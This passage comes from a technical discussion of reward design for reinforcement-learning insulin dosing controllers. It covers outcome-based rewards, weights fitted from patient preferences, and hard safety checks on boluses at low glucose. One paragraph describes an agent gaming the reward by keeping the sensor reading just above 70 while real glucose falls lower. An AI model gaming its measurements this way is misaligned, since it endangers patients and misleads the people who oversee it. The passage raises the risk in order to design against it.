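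An agent with a separate value for each reward term could put glucose ahead of the rule at every decision. It would consider only the actions whose glucose value is within a small margin of the best, and choose the one that is best for the rule. These small losses can add up, however. Giving up 50 points at each of GUIDE's 24 decisions could lower the discounted glucose return by about 960.

Neither GUIDE nor the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues includes a method of this kind. The insulin algorithm of Thomas and colleagues also has two steps, but it applies the safety requirement first, then maximises the glucose reward among the policies that remain. Its success supports ranking the aims instead of adding them up, but is not evidence for the particular order described here.

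### Rewarding outcomes instead of behaviour

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, would drop the bolus rule from the reward. They think a reward should express the results people want, and that extra terms tend to carry the designer's ideas about how to do the task. Most of GUIDE's rule terms score behaviour rather than results.

Their first step is to ask why each objective matters until they reach something that matters in itself. For example, the reason to avoid a second bolus within three hours is that the doses may overlap, which matters because glucose may fall too low. A patient might add that injections are a nuisance. The reward would then include minutes of low glucose and the number of injections, but not the time between injections.

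The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which and assigns each a measurement cost, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers all the outcomes of interest. A variable is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. This step could bring the old rule back, because dose timing is one of the causes of low glucose and costs nothing to record. If the other causes were also cheap to measure, the algorithm might select them all and leave out low glucose itself. A continuous glucose monitor reduces this risk by making low glucose cheap to measure too. Shi and Knox also allow shaping terms to be added back if the outcomes alone give the agent too little to learn from.

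The third step fits the weights by asking someone to choose between imaginary days. Suppose a patient prefers a day with five injections and 30 minutes of low glucose to one with three injections and 45 minutes. For this patient, two extra injections are less bad than 15 extra minutes, so one injection is less bad than 7.5 minutes. The next question might change the 45 minutes to 38, to test whether an injection is worse than 4 minutes. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights, so the number of questions stays manageable.

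Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because no question repeats what earlier answers have settled. But this method can't detect a mistake. If the patient misreads the first pair, the method rules out the true weight, and every later answer will look consistent with the wrong answer.

An agent can game outcome measures too. If it learned when the sensor reads high, it could keep the reading just above 70 while real glucose was lower. The framework addresses this by using several measures, so that an agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. Shi and Knox offer theory and driving examples but no experiments. In tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found some support for fitting weights from choices between imaginary outcomes, but they didn't train agents with those weights either.

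### Rules that state a preference

Some rules protect things patients care about besides glucose control. For example, a patient may not want an app to wake them at three in the morning for a small correction, even if the correction would help. If a designer removed a rule against waking the patient because it concerns behaviour rather than glucose, the patient would lose that protection.

The framework can handle this example by counting each waking as an outcome. That would improve on a rule based on the time of day, since it would cover daytime sleep and exclude messages that woke nobody. But the waking follows so directly from the recommendation that the new term would work much like the old penalty, and somebody would still have to decide how many minutes of high glucose a night's sleep is worth. Other preferences are harder to restate as outcomes. A person who dislikes injecting in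 front of colleagues objects to the act itself, and no later measurement will record that objection.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets patients express both sorts of preference. The patient draws a line under a record of past glucose and insulin, high where the controller did what the patient wants and low where it didn't, and a model learns a reward from the drawing. For the bolus rule, the patient could draw the line low wherever a second injection felt too soon after the first. In tests on three simulated patients, the controller learned from labels on actions to prepare for meals, which raised time in range after meals by 10 percent. The labels came from preset formulas, so the study shows that a controller can learn from feedback about actions, but it doesn't show what real patients would ask for.

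To keep a careless drawing from causing harm, the method penalises the controller for departing from a policy trained only to reduce glucose risk. The patient uses a slider to set how much the preferences count relative to that penalty. The method therefore still needs a weight, but the patient sets it instead of the designer, which may be the right choice.

### Doses that no reward should buy

A second bolus after two hours is sometimes good treatment, but a bolus at a glucose of 60 mg/dL never is. The American Diabetes Association advises against giving insulin when glucose is low, with no exception for patients whose glucose would be better later in the day. Zhao recommends that designers document which safety rules must never be broken.

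Zhao warns that optimisation can trade away a large negative reward, and there are other reasons not to rely on a penalty for such a rule. A penalty acts only during training, so once the system is in use, the patient's safety depends on what the network learned. That learning can carry over poorly to new patients, as it did with the policies that Kwon and colleagues transferred. Training may also fall short of the best policy. Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm with limited data can return a harmful policy even when harm is penalised.

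A larger penalty doesn't fix these problems, and neither does a limit on the average amount of violation. Zhao notes that such limits may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests checking individual actions and giving clinicians the authority to intervene.

To prevent insulin doses when glucose is low, the check can be one line of code that blocks any bolus when the sensor reads below a threshold. It should block the dose outright, whereas the predictive shield only makes it less likely. The designer can also keep a penalty in training so that the agent learns to plan without the blocked doses. Because the sensor may read 75 when glucose is really 60, the threshold should be somewhat above 70, although this will block a few harmless doses.

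The three-hour rule should not be coded as a total ban, because that would also block second doses that patients need. To guard against overlapping insulin, the code should check how much insulin is still active or use a glucose forecast. The inconvenience of another injection can stay in the reward, with a weight that the patient has helped to set.
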